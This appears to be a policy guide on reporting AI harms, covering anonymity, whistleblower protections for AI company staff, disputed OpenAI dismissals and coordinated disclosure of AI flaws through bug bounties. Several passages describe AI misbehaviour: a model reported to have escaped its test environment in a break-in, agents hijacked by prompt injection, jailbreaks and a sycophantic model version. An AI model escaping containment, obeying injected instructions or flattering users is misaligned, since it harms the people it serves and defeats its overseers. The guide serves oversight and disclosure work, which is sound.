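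The Office also gained its main enforcement powers on 2 August, so it can now act on the reports it receives. It may struggle to investigate many complex reports at once, since its evaluation unit had only 36 staff that summer (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Ordinary users cannot complain to the Office anonymously. They have to use a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, which requires a name and contact details, though the Office treats complaints confidentially. The form also excludes complaints about the specific duties of general-purpose model makers, such as assessing the most serious risks. Someone whose brother became delusional while using a chatbot would have to give their name, and the complaint might still be outside the form's scope.

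### Reports of intimate harm

Users who report a mental health crisis or sexual abuse may be more afraid of their family or neighbours finding out than of the developer. Relatives often report on someone else's behalf, and a parent who stays anonymous can still expose a son by describing his breakdown. If possible, the parent should ask him first. The reporting form should list emergency contacts at the top, because staff can't send help to someone they can't identify.

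A public database needs much less detail than the people who investigate the report:

| Remove | Publish instead |
|---|---|
| Names, usernames, faces and voices | The reporter's role, such as user or parent |
| Exact age, town, school or employer | A broad age group and the country |
| Exact date and time | The month and the model version |
| The full conversation | A short paraphrase of the harmful part |
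| Sexual images of a child, links to them, and prompts that could recreate them | The product and the type of abuse |

Combinations also need checking. "A teenager in Luxembourg, in March, with a rare illness" may identify one person, although no single detail does.

Nobody should upload an abusive image of a child to a reporting form as proof. Specialist services are safer, such as Take It Down, run by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It creates a digital fingerprint of the image on the person's own device, so the person never has to send the image to anyone. Participating platforms then use the fingerprint to look for copies.

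Removing details that could identify a reporter can also hide safety patterns. NASA's public reports replace airport names with "ZZZ", which protects pilots but stops readers from seeing whether one airport has more problems than the rest. The Danish authority found that dangerous runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway by mistake, happened mainly at one airport with a complicated layout. It could find this only because its own staff still had the locations. AI databases should likewise keep a restricted copy with exact dates and full conversations for as long as investigators need it.

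### Does anonymity invite false reports?

Anonymity makes it safer to lie and harder for the accused to show that the reporter holds a grudge. Invented reports can also distort pooled statistics. But the hotline figures suggest that anonymous reports are often sound. NAVEX found that online reports were more likely than others to be anonymous, yet investigators confirmed a substantial share of the online reports. This is only indirect evidence, since many people who report online give their names.

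More reports don't necessarily uncover more misconduct. In a laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (*Whistleblower Protection*, 2020) found that protecting whistleblowers increased reporting but didn't bring the expected improvements in detecting or deterring misconduct. False claims and less informative reports explained only part of this. Anyone who runs a reporting channel should therefore judge it by what it uncovers, not by how many reports it receives.

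A recipient can often check a report without knowing who sent it. If the report is about a chatbot's answers, someone else can run the same prompts. If it is about a company's decisions, the recipient can ask through the reply box for a document's title and date, then demand that document and others from the company. An insider could also describe something the company hasn't announced yet, such as a planned release, and the recipient could wait to see whether it happens. A lawyer can confirm that a client works at the company without naming the client.

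A second source also helps, if the two people aren't repeating the same rumour. The support group Psst lets people store an encrypted account in a digital "Safe" and choose to hear from the group only if others raise similar concerns.

These checks don't work for every allegation. If an employee anonymously reports that a manager made a threat in a private conversation, and there is no recording or other witness, the report can justify asking questions but not punishing the manager. The employee may have to choose between staying anonymous and proving the claim.

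## Protecting employees and contractors who report

An employee who gives up anonymity to prove a claim needs protection from retaliation. In the US, that protection depends on where the person works and what they reported. Most laws for private companies protect people who report illegal acts, so they may not protect someone who reports one of the many AI dangers that are legal.

### When the danger is legal

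In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use the Hugging Face break-in to illustrate the problem. They think it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had realised beforehand that a model could escape from its test environment and had warned a government agency. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only from government employees. Federal laws for private workers cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

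California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who have good reason to think they are reporting a violation of law. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI and the law, calls it the most important existing protection for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. It would protect an engineer who reports that the company faked safety results to deceive investors, but not one who reports that the company ran genuine tests in a poorly sealed environment, unless some law required better sealing.

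### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In 2024, OpenAI's terms for departing staff included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity (shares he had already earned) at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, which someone with a less newsworthy story could not have counted on.

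In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity". They asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement terms that covered criticism about risks, to set up a way to raise concerns anonymously, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

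Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, about OpenAI's agreements with staff. According to *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's CITP, they alleged that the agreements required staff to get approval before telling federal authorities anything and to give up any reward for whistleblowing. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

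### State and EU laws in force

California partly closed the gap with the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) of 2025. Since January 2026, it has protected some employees who report a danger even if the company has broken no law. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The employee's job must also include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model.

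Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, it must share reports and responses with its directors and officers, except those accused in the report.

New York has no such threshold. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects employees and individual contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues call New York the exception among the states, but Illinois added a similar danger test to its Whistleblower Act, effective January 2025.

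Connecticut's general whistleblower statute, section 31-51m, covers only suspected violations of law reported to a public body. The state also has an unusual free-speech law for private workplaces, section 31-51q. In *Trusz v. UBS Realty* (2015), the state supreme court held that this law can protect staff who warn of threats to health and safety as part of their job. It is uncertain how much the law would help an engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. For staff in Connecticut, the state's 2026 AI law may also be worth checking for any protection specific to frontier developers.

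The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has explicitly covered the AI Act since August 2026, protects the widest range of people, including volunteers and job applicants. It applies to reports of breaches of EU law that have happened or are very likely to happen, but not to reports of dangers that involve no such breach.

### The federal proposals and where they stand

Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. The bill, which has not become law, would protect people who report a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee. Grassley's office reports in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support.

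In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress almost always passes that bill, but negotiators can drop such amendments. The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December, so anyone relying on the amendment would need to confirm that it is in the version the president signs.

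Representatives from both parties released *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) on 4 June. ArentFox Schiff, in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, reported that many observers thought it unlikely to pass. The draft defines an "AI violation" to include only breaches of federal law, but it also refers to the law for government employees, which covers substantial and specific dangers. A court might read that reference as giving AI workers the same protection, but the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions only violations of federal AI law. If Congress wants to cover dangers, it should add them to the definition explicitly.

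The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. That might include SB 53's whistleblower rules. New York's section 740 would still apply because it covers every industry.

The first table compares who can report what, and to whom. The defence-bill amendment has no separate row because it is so similar to Grassley's bill.

| Law or bill | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom |
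|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A manager, or a colleague in the same kind of role with power to investigate; the state attorney general; a federal authority |
| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees; individual contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body |
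| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | A supervisor or public body |
| Connecticut, section 31-51m | Employees | A suspected violation of law | A public body |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU laws | The employer or an authority; the public, under conditions |
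| Grassley's bill (proposed) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A violation of federal law, a failure to respond properly to a danger, or weak security around advanced AI | A manager, regulator, law enforcement agency or member of Congress |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Employees and independent contractors | A violation of federal AI law; possibly some dangers | As in Grassley's bill |

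All of these laws can protect a reporter who turns out to be wrong. The second table shows what the reporter must believe, what each side must prove in a retaliation case, and what the reporter can win.

| Law or bill | Belief required | Burden of proof | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Reasonable cause to believe | Shifts to the employer once the report is shown to have contributed | Court orders to stop retaliation; lawyers' fees; remedies under other state laws |
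| New York | Reasonable belief | Mostly on the employee | Reinstatement, back pay, lawyers' fees; punitive damages in the worst cases |
| Illinois | Good-faith belief | Mostly on the employee | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, lawyers' fees |
| Connecticut | Suspicion; no protection for a report the employee knows is false | Mostly on the employee | Reinstatement, back pay, lawyers' fees |
| EU directive | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | On the employer, once the person shows that they reported and then suffered harm | Set by each country, including compensation and temporary court orders |
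| Grassley's bill and the Great American AI Act draft | Reasonable belief | Shifts to the employer, as in SB 53 | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages, legal costs |

### One engineer and three conversations

Suppose an engineer at a large developer looks after the isolated environment where the company tests AI agents. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the engineer finds that agents can reach a shared store of software packages, and thinks an agent could use it to get onto the internet and attack another company.

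| Law or bill | Tells a manager | Then tells a regulator | Then tells a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Protected if the danger is catastrophic or the company is breaking SB 53 | Protected on the same conditions | Not protected |
| New York | Protected if the danger is to public health or safety | Protected on the same condition | Not protected |
| Illinois | Protected if the danger is to employees, public health or safety | Protected on the same condition | Not protected |
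| Connecticut | Perhaps, under the free-speech law | Protected if the engineer suspects a violation of law | Perhaps, under the free-speech law |
| EU directive | Protected if a breach of the AI Act has happened or is very likely | Protected on the same condition | Protected if the authority fails to act in time, or in an emergency |
| Grassley's bill | Probably protected | Protected | Not protected |
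| Great American AI Act | Protected if the company is breaking federal law | Protected on the same condition | Not protected |

#### The manager

SB 53's threshold is a serious obstacle to protecting people who report. An engineer who foresaw exactly what later happened at Hugging Face would struggle to argue that it threatened more than 50 lives or $1 billion of property. The engineer's warning might not meet even New York's test, since a break-in at a software company isn't obviously a danger to public health or safety. Grassley's bill would help because it covers national security.

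But the engineer in California may have a better argument. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, which must cover risks from models used inside the company. If the company promises in its framework that test environments are sealed, it violates SB 53 by running a leaky one, however small the likely damage. California's general statute would then also protect employees whose jobs fall outside SB 53's definition. The engineer should therefore read the framework before writing to the manager, and quote the promise the company has broken.

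The wording of a first warning would matter under Grassley's bill too. The bill protects reports that a company has failed to respond properly to a danger. Read literally, it might not cover a first report of a leak, because the company hasn't yet had time to respond. A court would probably not read it that literally, but an employee or contractor would be safer writing "the present safeguards are not an adequate response to this risk" than "I've found a leak".

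A dated email to the manager is also evidence that makes it hard for the company to claim later that nobody knew about the leak, or that it decided to dismiss the engineer before anyone raised a concern. But the email identifies the engineer, who is then unlikely to stay anonymous when reporting to a regulator.

#### The regulator

Suppose the manager does nothing for a month. In California, the engineer can go to the state attorney general, whose office has a whistleblower hotline. New York normally expects employees to try to tell their employer before going to a public body, which this engineer has done. In the EU, the engineer can go straight to the AI Office, although a danger from a model used only inside the company may not count as a breach.

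New safety rules could give the engineer more protection without a new whistleblower law. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for wording on AI containment in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced AI. If Congress required developers to contain models under test, a test environment that failed to do so would be illegal, and ordinary whistleblower statutes would cover a report about it.

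#### The journalist

Going to a journalist is the riskiest choice. None of the US statutes and bills in the table lists the press as a recipient, though Connecticut's free-speech law may add some protection. A confidentiality agreement would probably still bind the engineer, and the company could sue.

The EU directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances. The engineer can go public if the authority has taken no appropriate action by its three- or six-month deadline, if the public is in imminent danger, or if the authority might be colluding with the company or evidence might disappear. This rule is sensible because it gives companies and regulators a reason to answer reports promptly. US employees considering talking to the press need a lawyer first.

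### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Retaliation can be hard to prove because companies rarely write down that they dismissed someone for raising a concern. In most of the US, companies can dismiss people without giving a reason, and they hold the emails and performance reviews that might show what happened. Many employees have also missed a deadline or annoyed a colleague at some point, so the company can often cite another reason for the dismissal.

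Burden-shifting rules work in two steps. Under SB 53, the employee first has to show that the report was more likely than not a *contributing factor* in the dismissal, though not necessarily the only or main one. The company then has to meet a much higher standard, proving by *clear and convincing evidence* that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons.

Suppose the company says it dismissed the engineer for missing deadlines. The engineer shows that the dismissal came two weeks after the warning, and that the manager complained about the warning in a message. After hearing both sides, the judge thinks there is roughly a 60 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed the engineer anyway. If the engineer had to prove that the warning made the difference, the company would win. Under SB 53 the engineer should win, because a 60 per cent chance falls short of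 clear and convincing evidence.

Grassley's bill and the Great American AI Act draft use the burden of proof from a law that protects airline workers. The same standard already applies to financial whistleblowers, and in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) the US Supreme Court held that they don't have to prove that their employer meant to retaliate. Employees of AI companies would probably benefit from that ruling.

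The company can still win if it can show from its records, for example, that it had begun disciplinary proceedings before the warning, or that it dismissed other people who missed as many deadlines. The employee also has to show that the people who made the decision knew about the report, which is difficult for someone who reported anonymously.

A court case can take years. SB 53 lets an employee ask for a temporary order in the meantime, and the judge has to consider whether the retaliation would deter colleagues from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. Under Grassley's bill, the employee would have to complain to the Department of Labor first and could go to a federal court, with a jury, if the department reached no decision within 180 days. The bill borrows its procedures from an airline law that gives people only 90 days to complain, so an AI employee who spent four months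 negotiating with the company might lose the right to sue.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

#### The safety executive

In January, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and attributed it to "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation, which is a warning to the remaining staff.

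The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The timing is suspicious, but people who raise safety concerns can also commit misconduct, and whistleblower laws aren't meant to protect them from the consequences. In court, it would help to know when the complaint against her arrived, who investigated it, and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints about other people.

SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because concerns about child safety rarely involve a single incident that harms more than 50 people. California's general statute would have covered her only if she could show that she had reported a suspected violation of law. Grassley's bill would have fit her case better, since a danger to children's health could count as a danger to public health.

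#### The three researchers

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by critics of the company, reports that OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

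All three dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak had been a point of contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He says he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could see because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes.

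OpenAI has published no detailed evidence for its accusation, and the researchers' accounts come from people with an obvious interest in the outcome. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee can have permission to talk to an auditor and still share something the permission didn't cover. To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to see the instructions the researchers received and what they passed on.

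Even if the researchers could prove that they were fired for talking to METR, whistleblower law might not protect them. METR is not a manager, a regulator or a member of Congress, so neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill lists it as a protected recipient. They would have a better case if they could link the dismissals to concerns they had raised inside the company.

This is a serious weakness, because developers increasingly invite outside auditors to interview their staff. An auditor can't expect frank answers from people who might lose their jobs for giving them. Legislators could add outside auditors to the list of protected recipients. Until then, auditors should ask the developer to state in writing what staff may tell them, and to promise not to punish anyone who keeps to those terms. Staff should keep a copy.

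### Does SB 53 protect too few people?

OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* calls SB 53 a step in the right direction but prefers Grassley's bill, which covers more people and more kinds of reports. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

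The definition leaves out many people who are well placed to notice a problem. A contractor who rates a model's answers might be the first to see that it gives instructions for a weapon. A software engineer might overhear that the company skipped a safety test. Neither is clearly "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents. Staff often can't be sure whether the definition includes them, and those who are unsure may say nothing.

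The catastrophic threshold is an even greater problem. The staff who thought the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was "off" would have had no protection under SB 53 for objecting, even if their whole job was safety. The model's flattery may have harmed many people, but in separate conversations, and SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident.

*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits SB 53 with requiring a secure internal channel and making companies tell staff about their rights. Protections can't encourage people to report if they don't know about them. Companies can inform staff either by posting a permanent workplace notice and giving new and remote staff equivalent notices, or by sending every covered employee a written notice each year that they must acknowledge.

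SB 53 preserves other employees' general right to report violations of law, which now include breaches of a company's safety framework, so critics can overstate the gap in protection. These employees still lack protection for reporting a danger that violates neither the law nor the framework, and a vague framework leaves more dangers in that category. The simplest improvement would be to copy New York's danger test and extend it to all of the developer's employees and contractors.

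### Three gaps in the federal bills

Sayidali and colleagues support Grassley's bill but propose three changes. Sayidali's coauthor Koch runs the support group AIWI, so they are advocates as well as analysts. The first and third changes would need only modest edits to the bill's text.

#### Agreements that frighten people into silence

Grassley's bill would prevent companies from using contracts to take away employees' right to report. But an employee who doesn't know about this protection may still obey the contract. In March 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when courts wouldn't enforce them.

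In finance, the SEC's Rule 21F-17 makes it a violation to impose an agreement that stops people from reporting to the SEC, even if the company never enforces it. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. Companies still write such agreements despite the fines, but a similar rule for AI would at least let a regulator act on a contract like OpenAI's before an employee had to risk $2 million to challenge it.

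#### Testers the developer doesn't pay

The bills protect only people who work for pay, so they leave out unpaid academics and volunteers who test a company's models. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can justify closing a tester's account, but worry that companies will use the terms to remove people who find something embarrassing.

They also credit the defence-bill amendment with extending protection to contractors, although Grassley's original bill already includes independent contractors. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that evaluators contracted to test frontier models could still lack protection. For example, the bill may not help an auditing firm's employee if the developer retaliates by cancelling the firm's contract, because the developer never employed that person.

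Whistleblower law should cover contracted evaluators, since they see confidential information and depend on the developer for work. Unpaid testers would probably benefit more from a safe harbor in which the developer promises not to close their accounts, because that is the threat they face. Reinstatement and back pay would do little for someone who never had a job there.

#### Equity

Shares make up much of the pay at many leading AI companies. Staff at a private company can often sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so it can threaten to exclude anyone who causes trouble. It isn't clear whether the bills would treat this, or cancelling someone's shares, as retaliation. Courts might also find the value of a private company's shares too speculative to award.

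Suppose an engineer earns a salary of $300,000 and has $2 million in vested shares. The company fires the engineer for making a report and cancels the shares, and a court orders reinstatement after six months. Double back pay would come to $300,000 plus interest. Unless the court also restored the shares or awarded damages for them, that would be about $1.7 million less than the shares were worth. Sayidali and colleagues want the bill to include a sentence that explicitly defines cancelling equity as retaliation. The sentence should also cover excluding employees from share sales, because they can't use shares they can't sell to pay for a lawyer.

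### Secrets and security

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what staff disclose. A report on security flaws in a test environment may explain how to escape it, and a developer's training methods would be valuable to a rival. A disgruntled employee could also describe an ordinary disagreement as a danger. Without any enforceable confidentiality agreements, an AI company would struggle to protect its model weights from theft, which is also a safety problem.

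Industry was divided over SB 53. According to the California Assembly, Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Other industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it. These positions covered the whole bill, so they don't show what each organization thought of the whistleblower rules.

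Wilson, Gibson and colleagues argue in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (2025) that good drafting can protect both whistleblowers and trade secrets. SB 53 does this mainly by limiting who receives a report. It exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and the attorney general must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing reports to other officials. Grassley's bill also keeps reports within the company and government. These limits weaken the case for excluding contractors or protecting reports only when the danger is very high, because a mistaken report to the attorney general reveals nothing to a competitor.

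The limits leave an employee with no recourse if the government ignores the report. The EU directive handles this better by allowing public disclosure as a last resort. A US version could require the employee to leave out technical details that would help an attacker, since the public can understand that a company ignored a warning without learning how to exploit the fault.

Since 2016, federal trade secrets law has protected people who confidentially give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. As with most whistleblower statutes, someone who reports a danger that breaks no law can't safely rely on it. Grassley's bill protects only "lawful" acts of reporting, so if an employee copied secret files to show a danger, the company might argue that the bill doesn't protect them. The engineer would do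 better to describe the leak, list the documents that prove it, and let the regulator demand them.

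## Reporting a finding to the developer and checking the repair

Most people who find a flaw, whether inside or outside the company, want the developer to fix it. The staff who receive a report have to reproduce the behaviour, judge how serious it is and pass it to a team that can fix it. Existing forms often don't collect the information staff need to do this. *FLARE-AI* compares 12 reporting systems run or proposed by developers, security agencies, incident databases and others. The shortest form has 7 fields and the longest 53, and most record little about the system beyond the model's name. A model like Claude has several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or another company's software, so staff who know only the name may test a different version or setup from the one that produced the flaw.

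### What a usable report contains

Here is a short report on an invented flaw in an invented recipe chatbot called Ladle.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | Ladle often puts gelatine, which comes from animals, in desserts for people who say they are vegetarian. |
| System | Ladle 3.2, free plan, website, memory off. Tested from the UK on 9 and 10 November 2026. Underlying model unknown. |
| Steps | Open a new chat. Type "I'm vegetarian. How do I make a strawberry mousse that sets firmly?" Read the ingredients. |
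| Expected behaviour | A plant-based setting agent, such as agar. Ladle's help page promises to respect any diet the user mentions. |
| How often | 14 of 50 differently worded requests, each in a new chat: 28 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 17 to 42). With "no gelatine" added to the same requests: 0 of 50. |
| Who is harmed | Vegetarians, and people who avoid gelatine for religious reasons. Minor for most individuals, but many users could be affected. No known case of anyone eating the dessert. |
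| Other systems | A second recipe app made the same mistake in 11 of 50 tries. Its maker has a separate report. |
| Evidence | All 100 Ladle transcripts, including the correct answers, and the rule used to grade them. |
| Publication | Not yet public. Planned for 10 February 2027, but the date is open to discussion. Please don't publish the reporter's name. |

The confidence interval comes from Wilson's formula, which works better on small samples than the usual textbook one. With a failure rate *p* of 0.28, *n* = 50 tries and *z* = 1.96:

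(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 0.17 to 0.42

The interval applies only to requests like these 50.

The evidence should include the system's correct answers as well as its failures, because ten failures mean little without the number of attempts, as practitioners in the shopping-chatbot study said. Experts consulted for *FLARE-AI* wanted reporters to rate the harm to one person separately from the harm to society, since flattery or subtle misinformation can look trivial in one conversation and do serious damage across millions of them. Some also doubted that outsiders could tell whether training data or a system prompt had caused a flaw, so it is better to write "unknown" than to guess at the cause.

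Including a session identifier in a report helps staff find the conversation in their logs, but it also lets them find the reporter's account. Recipients say they need to know whether a flaw is already public, or soon will be, so they can decide what to handle first, but only two of the 12 systems included a question about this.

### How software security does it

In coordinated disclosure, the finder normally proposes a deadline in the private report. The finder publishes the details once the vendor has released a patch and users have had time to install it. If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder normally publishes anyway. Otherwise a vendor could keep a flaw secret for years and leave its customers exposed.

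Willis (2025) describes the rules at Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Vendors get 90 days to fix a bug, and if they meet the deadline, users get another 30 days to install the patch. In 2025 the team also began announcing, about a week after each report, which vendor and product it concerns and when the deadline expires. For flaws that attackers are already using, the team cuts the 90 days to seven.

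Deadlines seem to work. Google Project Zero (2019) found that one vendor responded 40 per cent faster over a seven-year period and that another doubled the regularity of its security updates. The team had extended only 10 of 2,103 deadlines. But it was evaluating its own policy, and much else in software security changed over those seven years.

Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter. Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in other people's software, and from 1 January 2027 it will normally publish serious ones after 30 days instead of 90, and the rest after 45. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the company no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months, because another model is increasingly likely to find the same bug. Zorz also reports that Anthropic had missed its own 90-day deadline for some serious flaws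 and was still holding those reports.

### Where AI flaws differ

A software bug usually appears every time under the same conditions. Ladle's flaw appears in about a quarter of tries, so "fixed" has to mean that the rate is below an agreed level. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of text that hijacks a user's AI agent only if the attack succeeds at least half the time. This rule screens out flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works 28 per cent of the time, which would hijack about 280 of every 1,000 agents that read the text.

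Developers can also deny that a behaviour is a flaw. Whether a joke is offensive is more open to dispute than whether strangers should be able to read a password file. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope, so a reporter can quote the developer's own documents. In April 2025, for example, users could have pointed out that OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy. The definition is less useful when a developer has promised little. At a 2024 exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON, participants received documents stating each model's intended use, and an independent panel settled disputes about their reports. This seems better than letting developers judge complaints about themselves.

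Repairs can also take longer. A developer may have to retrain the model, which can change behaviour unrelated to the report. It can often add a filter or edit the system prompt in the meantime, so a reporter should ask for two dates, one for the stopgap and one for the lasting repair. Users of a hosted chatbot don't have to install the repair, so the 30-day wait after a patch serves little purpose. The developer of a downloadable model can't recall the copies people already have, so any wait may be too short.

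One flaw may affect several developers, because many products share a model and some jailbreaks work on models from rival companies. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, so the reporter has to notify each affected developer. It proposes a form with six required fields that can send one report to many recipients or produce a file for the reporter to send. The researchers have not yet measured whether the form speeds up repairs. Whoever sends the reports should propose the same publication date to every company, because the first announcement may show attackers how to exploit products that are still unrepaired.

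### What leading developers accept, pay for and keep secret

In 2021 Twitter ran one of the first bounties for finding bias instead of security holes. It offered a top prize of $3,500 for finding harm in the cropping tool that its users had already criticised. Few companies have followed its example. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks in their policies. Policies that covered AI flaws usually accepted reports of model theft (90 per cent) and prompt injection (71 per cent), in which hidden instructions take control of a model. They seldom accepted reports of jailbreaks (27 per cent) or hallucinations (17 per cent).

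The largest developers follow the same pattern.

| Channel | In scope | Top reward | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public bug bounty | Flaws in its code and infrastructure; the model's answers are excluded | Depends on the flaw | No disclosure before written confirmation |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that draw out detailed, harmful biological information | $35,000 | By application; non-disclosure agreement |
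| OpenAI, safety bounty | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account bans; jailbreaks are excluded | $7,500 | Same rules as its security bounty, with additions |
| OpenAI, biology bounty (April to June 2026) | One prompt that makes GPT-5.5 answer five biological safety questions | $25,000 | By application |
| Google, AI bounty | Security and abuse flaws in products such as Search, Gemini and Gmail; jailbreaks are excluded | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Reporter must verify the flaw and show a clear risk |

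The $7,500 figure comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and the biology bounty's terms come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). Google's lower maximum comes from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and the higher one from Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections as out of scope, but *FLARE-AI* counts three of Google's four categories of prompt attack as in scope, so anyone who has found a prompt attack should read Google's current rules.

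These bounties mostly pay for things an attacker could exploit. The pharmacist who shows that a chatbot gives cleaners fewer drug warnings than it gives nurses would probably earn nothing. OpenAI may be the most likely to pay, because it will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. Google and Anthropic still invite reports about what their models say. Anthropic gives one email address for these reports in its bounty policy of May 2026 and another in its disclosure policy, so it makes sense to send a report to both. Inconsistencies like this help explain why even experienced researchers told the *FLARE-AI* team they didn't know where to send reports.

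Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to keep the reporter's name private unless the law requires otherwise. In return, researchers must not tell anyone that a vulnerability exists until they have written notice from the company. Anthropic says it fully supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but the policy sets no date after which they may publish without its agreement. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which applies when the company is the one reporting a vulnerability, does set such a date, and the date holds even if the vendor doesn't reply. Outsiders who report to Anthropic deserve the same terms.

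The secrecy condition may not cover reports about the model's answers, since the disclosure policy excludes them. This is unclear, so it is worth settling by email before sending the details. Anthropic says plainly that it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is much stricter. Participants sign an agreement not to disclose any jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Secrecy about a working method for getting weapons information is reasonable, but a permanent ban prevents outsiders from learning how long a repair took or whether it lasted. Someone who doesn't want to sign can use the form in Anthropic's *Public vulnerability reporting*, which is open to anyone who has found a universal jailbreak in this area.

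### When the developer is silent, says no or wants permanent secrecy

Developers fail to respond to reports often enough that auditors should plan for it. Piao and colleagues describe researchers who told several companies that a single invisible character could disrupt their language software. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies had not fixed the problem at the time.

The timetable below suits a flaw that isn't causing serious harm yet. The 90-day and 30-day periods come from Project Zero, and the 15-day escalation and 14-day extension come from Anthropic's rules for other people's software.

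| Day | What the reporter does |
|---|---|
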